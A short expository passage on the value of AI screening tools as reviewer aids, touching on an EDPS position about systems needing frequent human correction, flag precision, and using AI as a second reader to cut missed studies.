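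The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in use until someone has fixed it. A tool with a precision of 32 percent can still be useful if its flags only tell a reviewer where to look, even though the reviewer would reject about two out of three. If the office sent the same flags straight to applicants as decisions, the tool would depend on constant correction to avoid harm, and the EDPS's objection would be justified.

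In some offices, the main benefit of an AI tool may be fewer misses, with no time saved. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a single reviewer wrongly excludes 13 percent of relevant studies when screening abstracts, and they suggest using AI as a second reader. If the AI independently caught nine in ten of those studies, the loss would fall to 1.3 percent. A permit office that can't afford a second reviewer could likewise have its tool check the file after the reviewer has reached her own findings.
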